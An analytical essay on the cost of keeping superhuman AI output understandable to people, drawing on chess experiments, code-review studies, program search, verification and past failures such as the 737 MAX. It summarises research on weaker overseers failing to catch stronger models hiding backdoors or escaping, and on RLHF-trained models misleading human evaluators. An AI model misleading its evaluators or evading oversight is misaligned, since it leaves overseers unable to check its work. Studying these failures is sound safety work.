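Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king's defences enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. One grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the calculations. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before studying it and two of four afterwards.

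Another idea was to give up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the original puzzles for this idea but missed it in a new one. Schut and colleagues suggest that people are used to weighing space and material differently from AlphaZero, and might need more examples.

The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. But the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

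This experiment is strong evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows. How much they can learn remains unknown, because the filters removed ideas that were hard to teach and the pupils were among the best players in the world. The lessons also took up scarce expert time, which counts toward the development tax.

Chess players have a strong incentive to spend time understanding an engine's recommendations, since they can't consult one during an ordinary tournament game. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) argues that after Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, players no longer had much reason to question its recommendations and concentrated on understanding them. This is an inference from the timing of a rise in draws, as the paper has no direct data on how players used engines.

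### When people stopped improving engines' play

In freestyle chess, also called centaur chess, players may consult engines during the game but choose the moves themselves. Garry Kasparov played in the first such event in 1998, when strong players and engines had complementary skills. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against confusing a team that is stronger than the person alone with one that is stronger than the engine alone. If a grandmaster rated 2800 joins an engine rated 3500 and the pair plays at 3500, the team is 700 points stronger than the grandmaster but no stronger than the engine.

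The best evidence that people once added something to engines' play comes from freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) estimated the players' ratings from the quality of their moves, as judged by another engine. Because engines playing alone tended to have longer games, they also repeated the calculation using only the first sixty moves of each game.

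| Players | Estimated rating | Without late moves |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Human-computer teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The teams' lead in 2007–08 was 121 points, or 56 without the late moves. The lead also depended on how play was measured. Regan's data page, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, ranks performances from 2005 to 2008 by how often players chose the same move as the judging engine, and teams took 85 of the top 100 places. But when he ranked performances by the size of the players' errors, teams took slightly fewer than half.

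By 2013 engines alone had almost matched the old teams, and Regan and colleagues concluded that the human advantage had disappeared. But a team in 2013 would also have had a 2013 engine, so the table cannot show whether a person would still have improved the engine's play. The researchers knew of no comparable freestyle event between 2008 and early 2014 that could answer this question.

Whether people can help chess engines also depends on the time limit. In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen reported that some players thought people no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each move. For example, people could notice where engines disagreed and have them look deeper, but this took time, and the disagreements became harder to find as engines improved.

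Later tournaments had mixed results. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a human-led team won an event with 30 entrants. In a 2017 tournament, an engine playing alone finished first and the best human-computer team finished third. People therefore probably stopped adding noticeable strength at tournament speeds sometime between 2008 and 2017. A match with the same engine and hardware on both sides, and a person on only one, would settle the date, but nobody seems to have run one.

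Software has since taken over even the choice between engines, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, found that a program imitating human play could in principle still complement a strong engine, but a trained network was better than an expert at deciding which of the two should move.

People may still help chess engines when they have days for each move. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an online discussion, quotes the world correspondence champion Jon Edwards on a 38-move manoeuvre that he believed no computer would find, in a game he did not win. Another participant pointed out that his only two wins in the final came from an opponent who entered the wrong move and one who withdrew. Because nearly every game is drawn, the results can hardly show what the human and the engine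 each contribute.

None of these results measures the legibility tax directly, because a team can play an engine's move without understanding it. The closest is Regan and colleagues' finding that teams steered games toward positions with fewer reasonable moves, much as people do when playing alone. If they did so because such positions are easier to follow, they were choosing legibility, and they still outplayed the engines of 2007–08. The same preference would hurt a team's play more if its engine handled every position better than its human players did.

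### Oversight across a capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to evade it. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Debate, two Houdinis argue opposite sides and the Guard decides who is right. The other two games were Mafia (a party game about hidden identities) and a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it.

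The researchers fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general capability were 400 Elo points above the initial overseer's. They allowed for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The estimated success rate was about 52% for Debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, and it was lower for stronger systems.

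A person differs from these Guards in one important way, because the next generation of AI will not make the person more capable. Engels and colleagues' formula for the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings at the particular game. If G stays fixed, everything depends on how much general capability improves H. Suppose the two start level and Houdini gains 400 points of general capability. If its skill at the game also rises by 400, the Guard's chance falls from 50% to 9%. If its skill rises by only 100, the Guard still wins 36% of the time.

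In Debate, Houdini's skill hardly changed with general capability, since each debater faced a capable opponent. On that evidence, a person might judge debates between stronger models about as well as before, provided the debaters do not collude. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's skill rose steeply, but only because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, which were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

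These results suggest that the cost rises for some kinds of oversight but not for others. The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and the models are now more than a year old. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training became unstable when the verifier was very weak. This also suggests that a large gap can cause problems, but both results concern checkability rather than legibility.

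### Cost per result and total cost

The total time people spend on legibility is the number of results multiplied by the time each one takes. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each code change, 100 changes a week take 50 hours and 1,000 take 500, even though no change has become harder to follow. To review 1,000 changes in 50 hours, the team would have to cut each review to three minutes.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) says that governing each AI-written software change must take less effort as the number of changes rises, or teams will skip governance under pressure. It recommends that people concentrate on decisions, which are rare, and leave routine changes to mechanical checks.

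At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew much more than the time each one took to review, so most of the extra burden seems to have come from volume. Volume alone also produces the slowdown in the Amdahl example. A company can respond to volume by hiring more reviewers or checking a sample, but neither helps if a result is too difficult for any reviewer to follow.

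### Separating the hypotheses

An experiment could hold human effort fixed and measure the tax across successive generations of models. Researchers would choose engineering tasks with measurable performance and plenty of room for improvement, and give each generation the same computing budget. For each task, a model would produce the best design it could and the best one that people could follow. The second design would count as legible only if engineers of similar skill could find, say, 80% of the faults planted in it within two hours. The difference in performance between the two designs would estimate the gross tax.

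Half the engineers would work alone and half with explanations from the model that produced the design. The hypotheses predict different results.

| Hypothesis | Expected change in the tax across generations |
|---|---|
| The legible share keeps shrinking | Rises, with or without explanations |
| People and machines share most abstractions | Stays roughly level |
| Better models give better explanations | Rises without explanations, but levels off or falls with them |
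| Olah's conjecture | Falls until models reach human level, then rises |

Older models often remain available, so a laboratory could test several generations at once instead of waiting years for new ones. Each reader would see only one design per task, so the growing volume of AI work would not affect the result.

A cheaper version could repeat Schut and colleagues' chess experiment with networks of increasing strength, give the grandmasters the same number of hours with each, and add a control group that studied ordinary puzzles. It would have to drop the filter for teachability, since that removes the ideas people are least likely to learn. If the grandmasters learned a smaller share of each stronger network's ideas, that would be direct evidence that the legible share is shrinking.

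## Can understanding be made cheaper?

A company that can't afford to pay people to read everything its AI systems produce can try to make reading cheaper before giving up on understanding it. Researchers have tried four main approaches, and each gives people a different kind of understanding.

| Approach | What it saves | What people still understand |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for the reader | Time spent looking for problems | The parts they check themselves |
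| Searching only among readable programs | Deciphering an opaque result afterwards | How the program works, though not always why it works so well |
| Replacing a complex system with a simpler imitation | Following the original system | The imitation |
| Formal verification | Reading the code for errors | What the program does, but not how |

### AI assistance for the reader

An assistant can summarise a piece of work, criticise it or write a first review for a person to correct. Unlike Kim and Lee's translator, it leaves the work unchanged.

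In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review short programs containing planted faults. The developers worked under three conditions: alone, with a review written by ChatGPT, and with a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers also presented this last review as automatically generated.

| Starting point | Average time | Planted faults found (median) | Confidence (out of 5) |
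|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 42 minutes | 50% | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 56 minutes | 50% | 3.7 |
| A review listing every planted fault | 57 minutes | 100% | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who started from them added few of the others. These developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments, many of them about minor issues, and looked mainly at the code it had flagged. They commented on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for developers working alone. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people finish their own review before they see the AI's.

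Current models presumably find many more faults than ChatGPT did in 2024. But even the complete review saved no time, because the developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. A better AI reviewer may therefore save little time unless people stop checking its comments, and then they would no longer learn much about the code.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which reviews also took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the fixes an AI proposed, because they checked those fixes. The delay disappeared when the company showed the fixes only to the code's author. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

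Assistance can improve accuracy even when it saves no time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly contributed by removing false alarms, since the assisted critiques reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's.

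That pattern is common. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the two studies reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), structured help gave human judges no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found an exception by relying on people only where the AI was unsure. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the web evidence the AI had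 found, but some of that gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

This method lets people skip about 85% of the sentences. However, the published percentages imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 skipped sentences, and that these account for about three-quarters of the errors left at the end.

People's accuracy also depends on what the AI shows them. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's verdict and reasoning, the raters did much better than unaided people on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but worse on those it had misjudged. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than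 working alone.

AI assistance is most clearly useful for work that people would otherwise skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code, and one said they didn't regularly do this themselves because it takes so long. At least one scientist used another AI tool, Claude Code, to check the AI's claims about the code. A second tool may catch the first one's mistakes, but the scientist can end up with a correct verdict on code that no person has understood.

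### Training on approval

If developers reward a model for convincing people, it may learn to make its mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens even when nobody intends it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.) In their programming experiment, they trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human approval, because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

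Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct. They approved 29.6% of the original model's incorrect programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found major bugs in the study that made its training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the researchers fixed these bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of ordinary training. The researchers do accept the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive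 to mislead people.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that as models were trained further to persuade, they made up more obvious falsehoods but became worse at recognising them. A careful reader might catch these, but asking the model to flag them would probably be a poor safeguard.

CriticGPT's training reduced this risk by having contractors plant bugs in code and describe them before rating critiques of it. Because the contractors knew what each critique should have found, a plausible one that missed the bug would have been easy to identify. Developers could similarly train models to write summaries and explanations, rewarding those that help readers find a known fault instead of those that readers like.

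### Searching among readable programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, searches for a program that builds a solution instead of searching for the solution directly. A person supplies a simple starting program and a way to score its results. The search then repeats three steps:

1. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
2. A computer runs each version and scores the result.
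3. The higher-scoring programs go into the pool from which the next round begins.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same cycle in AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's later system. FunSearch altered one function at a time, while AlphaEvolve can change much larger programs.

One problem given to FunSearch resembles the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same question with more features. With eight features, FunSearch found a collection of 512, and the previous record was 496.

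DeepMind's researchers learned more from a related problem, where they noticed that one solution had a hidden symmetry. Its 12 coordinates fell into four groups of three, and rotating the values within any group left the solution unchanged. They then searched only for solutions with that kind of symmetry, which let them tackle much larger cases and set a new record. Here legibility was worth the effort because it gave people an idea they could use to improve the next search.

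Readers learn much less from many evolved programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 searches by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common change was adjusting a number, although structural changes to the algorithm were among the most likely to raise the score. In the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.7 times as many numerical constants. A reader can see that a line multiplies a distance by 0.37, for example, without knowing why 0.37 works better than 0.4. About 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

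Programs are also less informative when what matters is their output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mainly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for mathematical objects. Someone can understand how such a program searches without knowing why the object it finds is so good.

Developers could ask for simpler programs directly. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can already consider program length and complexity when selecting programs, but it does so to keep the pool varied. A search could instead subtract points for every extra line or constant, much as CORELS penalizes each extra rule. Running the search with several penalty sizes would show how much performance is lost at each level of simplicity.

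The savings also come after a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. They presumably understood the problem better afterward, even where the winning program was still hard to understand.

### Replacing a system with a simpler imitation

Distillation starts with a complex system that already works. Researchers run it on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a simpler model to reproduce them. The simpler model may be a decision tree or a list of rules. If the outputs are numbers, a program can also search for a short equation that fits them.

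A neural network's outputs often contain more information than the original training data. A network that reads handwritten digits might give an image an 80% probability of being a 7 and a 15% probability of being a 1, and the simpler model can learn from this that the two look alike. In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used a neural network's outputs to train a decision tree on MNIST, the digit-recognition test. The tree classified at most 94.5% of test images correctly when trained on the correct labels alone, and 96.8% when trained on the network's outputs. The network scored 99.2%.

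The legibility tax in that experiment was about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which meant four times as many errors. The tree was still not fully legible, because each image passed through eight decisions and each decision weighed every pixel. MNIST is an easy test, so the loss could be larger on a harder problem.

A company can replace the original system with the imitation, which lowers accuracy but lets people follow every decision. Or it can keep the original and use the imitation only to explain it, which loses no accuracy, but the explanation is wrong whenever the two disagree. If they agree on 97% of a million loan decisions, the imitation gives the wrong outcome for 30,000 applicants, probably including many of the unusual cases that people most want explained.

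Even perfect agreement between two systems' outputs does not show that they work the same way. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write readable Python programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The paper describes the programs' accuracy as competitive, but warns that they may not match what causes the behaviour. Scientists can treat such a program as a hypothesis and test it, but an engineer who uses one to repair the original system may look for a fault in a mechanism the system does not have.

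### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification replaces much of the reading with a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. The historical baseline is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified it, reports that verifying 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code took 200,000 lines of proof. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, much of it spent on new research and tools.

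That comes to 300 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying a program with as many lines as the original version of Bun would take almost 1,800 person-years. A second project would not have to repeat all of seL4's research, but formal verification still takes so much work that companies have mostly reserved it for small, critical programs.

AI could greatly reduce this labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. They solved 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. These rates are not directly comparable because each language had a different number of problems. On a narrower test of Dafny verification, the best success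 rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

The models of 2026 are probably even better, since they can turn long mathematical proofs into Lean. But Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications, so the success rates they report don't account for the work of deciding what the code should do. People still have to do that work, or at least check it.

The company choosing between two sorting programs could write its specification in two lines:

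- Each record in the output is no smaller than the one before it.
- The output contains exactly the same records as the input, each the same number of times.

Without the second line, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. With both lines, the company could use the fast bitonic program without reading it, and its engineers would only have to understand those two lines. Sorting has an unusually short specification, though. A specification for a payroll system would have to state the tax rules, and an expert could easily overlook a mistake in it.

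A proof also covers only what the specification mentions, and it relies on assumptions. The seL4 project still tests its kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of the code is correct. Within those limits, verification can work very well. The project quotes researchers who tested CompCert, a verified compiler, for six years of processor time and found none of the middle-stage bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested.

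The difficulty comes when the code has to change. If customers want records with equal values to stay in their original order, the bitonic program no longer works, and someone has to write a new program and proof. An AI system may do both quickly. Without one, an engineer would have to start with code that nobody at the company has read. The proof might not help much, since even the seL4 team found theirs too large for one person to keep in their head.

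### Understanding everything a little or a few parts well

None of these approaches lets people understand everything in depth, so a team still has to choose where to spend its time. In an invented example, a team has 100 hours to study a system of 100 equally large modules. An engineer who studies a module for one hour can repair 20% of its faults, and one who studies it for ten hours can repair 90%. If the team gives each module an hour, it can repair 20% of all faults. If it instead spends ten hours on each of ten modules, it can repair more only when those ten contain more than 22% of the faults. If they contain half, it can repair 45%.

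A team that can tell which parts of a system matter most, such as payments or customer records, does better to understand those parts deeply, but a basic understanding of the whole system is more useful when failures could start anywhere. AI assistance can make that basic understanding easier to gain, and formal verification lets engineers rely on a module without studying its internals. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought that directing reviewers' attention could give reviewers more time for important, high-level concerns.

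Some teams seem to be reading less without choosing to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. Throughout the period studied, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. For "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group of contributors, the share reviewed fell below 30%.

There is little evidence that people who use tools to understand a system with less effort can still repair it unaided. Tufano, McAleese, Jain and their colleagues measured how well people judged work, but did not test whether they could repair a system without the tools. The accuracy of Jain and colleagues' unaided raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% over several rounds, but they had been practising the task itself. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, developers successfully extended AI-assisted code without AI,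 though the people who wrote that code had probably read much of it.

A company could test its engineers by planting a fault in a copy of its system, switching off the coding agents and timing the repair. It should choose the fault at random and keep the date secret so that the team can't study the relevant module beforehand.

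## What happened to costly checks in earlier industries?

Thorough checks take time and money, as legibility does, and people under pressure in companies and government agencies often cut them back long before AI wrote any code. Most of these checks tested whether a product was safe or sound. Only some required anyone to understand how it worked, so their history is an indirect guide to what will happen to legibility.

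### Boeing's 737 MAX

An American aircraft maker cannot sell a new model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The agency has too few specialists to examine everything, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' qualified employees do some of the work on its behalf. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

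Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and its managers wanted to avoid a requirement that pilots train in simulators. They also wanted to keep to the schedule, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. To save money, Boeing also cut 2,000 hours of repeat testing on the aircraft's electronics, or $200,000 of testing at the $100 an hour used in earlier examples.

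The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

Boeing had some warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four FAA representatives at Boeing who knew of this result told the agency, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

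Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and public safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and may have had too few experts on the project.

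The wider safety record supports the second view. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But airlines keep aircraft for decades, so much of that record reflects designs certified under earlier arrangements.

The MAX case also involves legibility. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function and were so fragmented that it was hard to tell whether the design complied with the rules. In 2016, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware that the company had just made the system more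 powerful. The House committee found that even Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

### NASA's shuttles

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) summarises the findings of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss. The joint around the seal had repeatedly behaved unexpectedly, but neither NASA nor the manufacturer tested it enough to find out why. NASA was also trying to fly more often. Before the launch, it required the contractor to prove that flying was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

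Redesigning and requalifying the booster took 32 months. A White House committee put the cost of recovering from the disaster at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. Only part of the $12 billion can be attributed to skipping the tests, because NASA would still have paid for at least some of the redesign if it had grounded the fleet earlier.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the "normalisation of deviance". Each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged seal, engineers and managers had more reason to accept the damage, and eventually they treated it as normal. On her account, nobody had to knowingly break a rule. She traced the change to overly ambitious goals at an agency short of resources.

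The same thing happened with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. In *History As Cause*, a chapter of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that foam had come off one part of the tank on 10% of flights with usable images. In January 2003 a piece struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and listed limited resources and schedule pressure among the organisational causes. The shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

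NASA had also cut inspections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that the Kennedy Space Center reduced mandatory government inspections by more than 80% after handing work to a contractor. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, government inspection points fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. The board called the weaknesses in quality assurance "unrelated to the Columbia accident" but warned that they could contribute to a future one.

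The inspections that remained may not have been strict. Inspectors at Kennedy recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections that could have led to one (0.014%), a rate the board considered statistically improbable. Managers had discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting work, so faults went unrecorded. The number of completed checks is therefore a poor measure of how carefully inspectors looked, as it is for silent approvals in code review.

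NASA had also accumulated something like comprehension debt. The shuttle's engineering drawings left out many changes made over two decades, and copies took up to four weeks to reach the board. These problems did not cause the accident either, but engineers dealing with an emergency in orbit could not have waited that long.

### The Mars failures of 1999

In the 1990s NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, promoted "faster, better, cheaper" missions. Two of them failed at Mars within three months, and inquiries linked both losses to inadequate testing.

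Mars Climate Orbiter flew too deep into the Martian atmosphere in September 1999. A contractor's ground software had reported the force of the spacecraft's thrusters in imperial units, while the navigators' software expected metric. NASA's mishap board named this error as the root cause. The board listed inadequate testing of the ground software and an understaffed navigation team among the contributing causes.

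NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The review board thought the lander's software had probably mistaken the jolt of the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers had tested the legs with the landing sensors wired incorrectly, and did not repeat that part of the test after correcting the wiring. The cause remains uncertain, partly because the project had saved money by leaving out equipment to transmit data during the descent. A separate review found that the project that built the lander and Mars Climate Orbiter was underfunded by at least 30%.

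The policy's overall record looks better than these two missions suggest. Howard McCurdy, a historian of the space programme, counted 16 missions, six of which failed. He noted that all 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single large probe to Saturn. Losing six cheap spacecraft may be acceptable when ten others succeed, but the same failure rate would be intolerable for an airliner.

### Credit ratings before 2008

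Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Before the financial crisis, they also rated securities built from thousands of home loans. A careful rating required data on the individual loans and a model that reflected how people were borrowing at the time. Both were expensive. In 2001, Frank Raiter, an analyst at Standard & Poor's, asked for loan-level data for one deal, and a manager called the request "totally unreasonable". Raiter later testified that the company had also delayed a better model, based on many more loans, because of its cost.

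Banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it had a model designed for their risks. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

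A better model would not have been enough, because analysts often overrode the one they had. The economists John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 related securities and found that a leading agency often gave the highest rating to a larger share of a deal than its main model supported. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, so the model's results had provided some warning.

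The commission's majority called the rating agencies key enablers of the crisis. Dissenting members put more weight on other causes, such as housing policy and the worldwide flow of credit. There is strong evidence that poor checking produced bad ratings, but it is harder to establish how much of the crisis those ratings caused, since lenders, banks and investors also made poor decisions.

### Why disasters are a biased sample

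Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but rarely investigate when someone relaxes a check and nothing goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 projects relax a check and 3% of them end in disaster, while another 1,000 keep it and 1% end in disaster. Investigators would study 40 disasters, 30 of which followed a relaxed check. But the other 970 projects that relaxed it would have come to no harm. Nobody could tell from the 40 disasters alone how dangerous relaxing the check had been.

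Investigators also know the outcome before they begin. An ignored memo looks damning after a crash, but engineers on successful projects write worried memos too. Cases where people dropped a costly check and no disaster followed are therefore especially useful, and one comes from software.

### The end of formal code inspections

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a strict way to inspect code. A trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester each studied the code, then met to go through it and record errors. The moderator later confirmed that the programmer had fixed them. Fagan recommended studying about 125 lines an hour before the meeting and covering about 150 an hour during it.

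At those speeds, four people would need a total of about 59 hours to inspect 1,000 lines, costing $5,900 at $100 an hour. A single colleague reading at the 400 lines an hour assumed for the Bun port would need two and a half hours, costing $250. Teams that wanted to release software every week had good reason to choose a single reviewer, and most did so without needing a regulator's approval. By the 2010s, one or two colleagues typically reviewed code at a large software company by leaving comments online.

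| | Formal inspection | Lightweight review |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | An insurance company's program, reported by Fagan in 1976 | About 2,500 reviews at Cisco, reported by the toolmaker SmartBear in 2006 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 38 | 32 |
| Share of known defects found | 82% | Unknown |

These figures do not show that the two methods are equally good. The programs and the definitions of a defect differed, and both reports came from people with an interest in the method. Fagan later said that inspections find 60 to 90% of defects. The Cisco reviews have no comparable figure because nobody counted the defects they missed.

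Better evidence comes from experiments that removed parts of the procedure. In 1993, Lawrence Votta of AT&T found that the inspection meeting produced only about 4% of the faults, because readers had already found the rest while preparing. In a later trial on a live project, he and his colleagues found that two inspectors did about as well as four. Much of the expense of inspection had therefore added very little. Automated tests on every change and online updates have also made many bugs cheaper to catch or repair.

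Software companies have seen no obvious collapse in quality as a result, though ordinary bugs seldom lead to an inquiry that might reveal one. But this is a weak precedent for removing human readers, because Votta's results support dropping the meeting and keeping the reading. In 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied three large open-source projects that used lightweight review, and estimated that components whose reviews had little participation had up to five additional defects after release. The recent fall in human review of AI-written code cuts the reading itself, which seems to have caught most of the defects.

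### Checks that survived

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new drug works. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated that the median trial supporting a drug approved in 2015 or 2016 cost $19 million, and many drugs need more than one such trial.

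The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little benefit to patients. Under pressure from people with AIDS and other serious diseases, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a faster route for some drugs in 1992, but kept the original requirement for most. The faster route lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company completes further trials afterwards. Some companies were slow to complete these trials, and in 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to make them do so.

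Flight software has also kept expensive checks. Under DO-178, the standard that aviation regulators accept, developers of the most critical software must trace every requirement to code and tests. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, and have people who didn't do the work check much of it.

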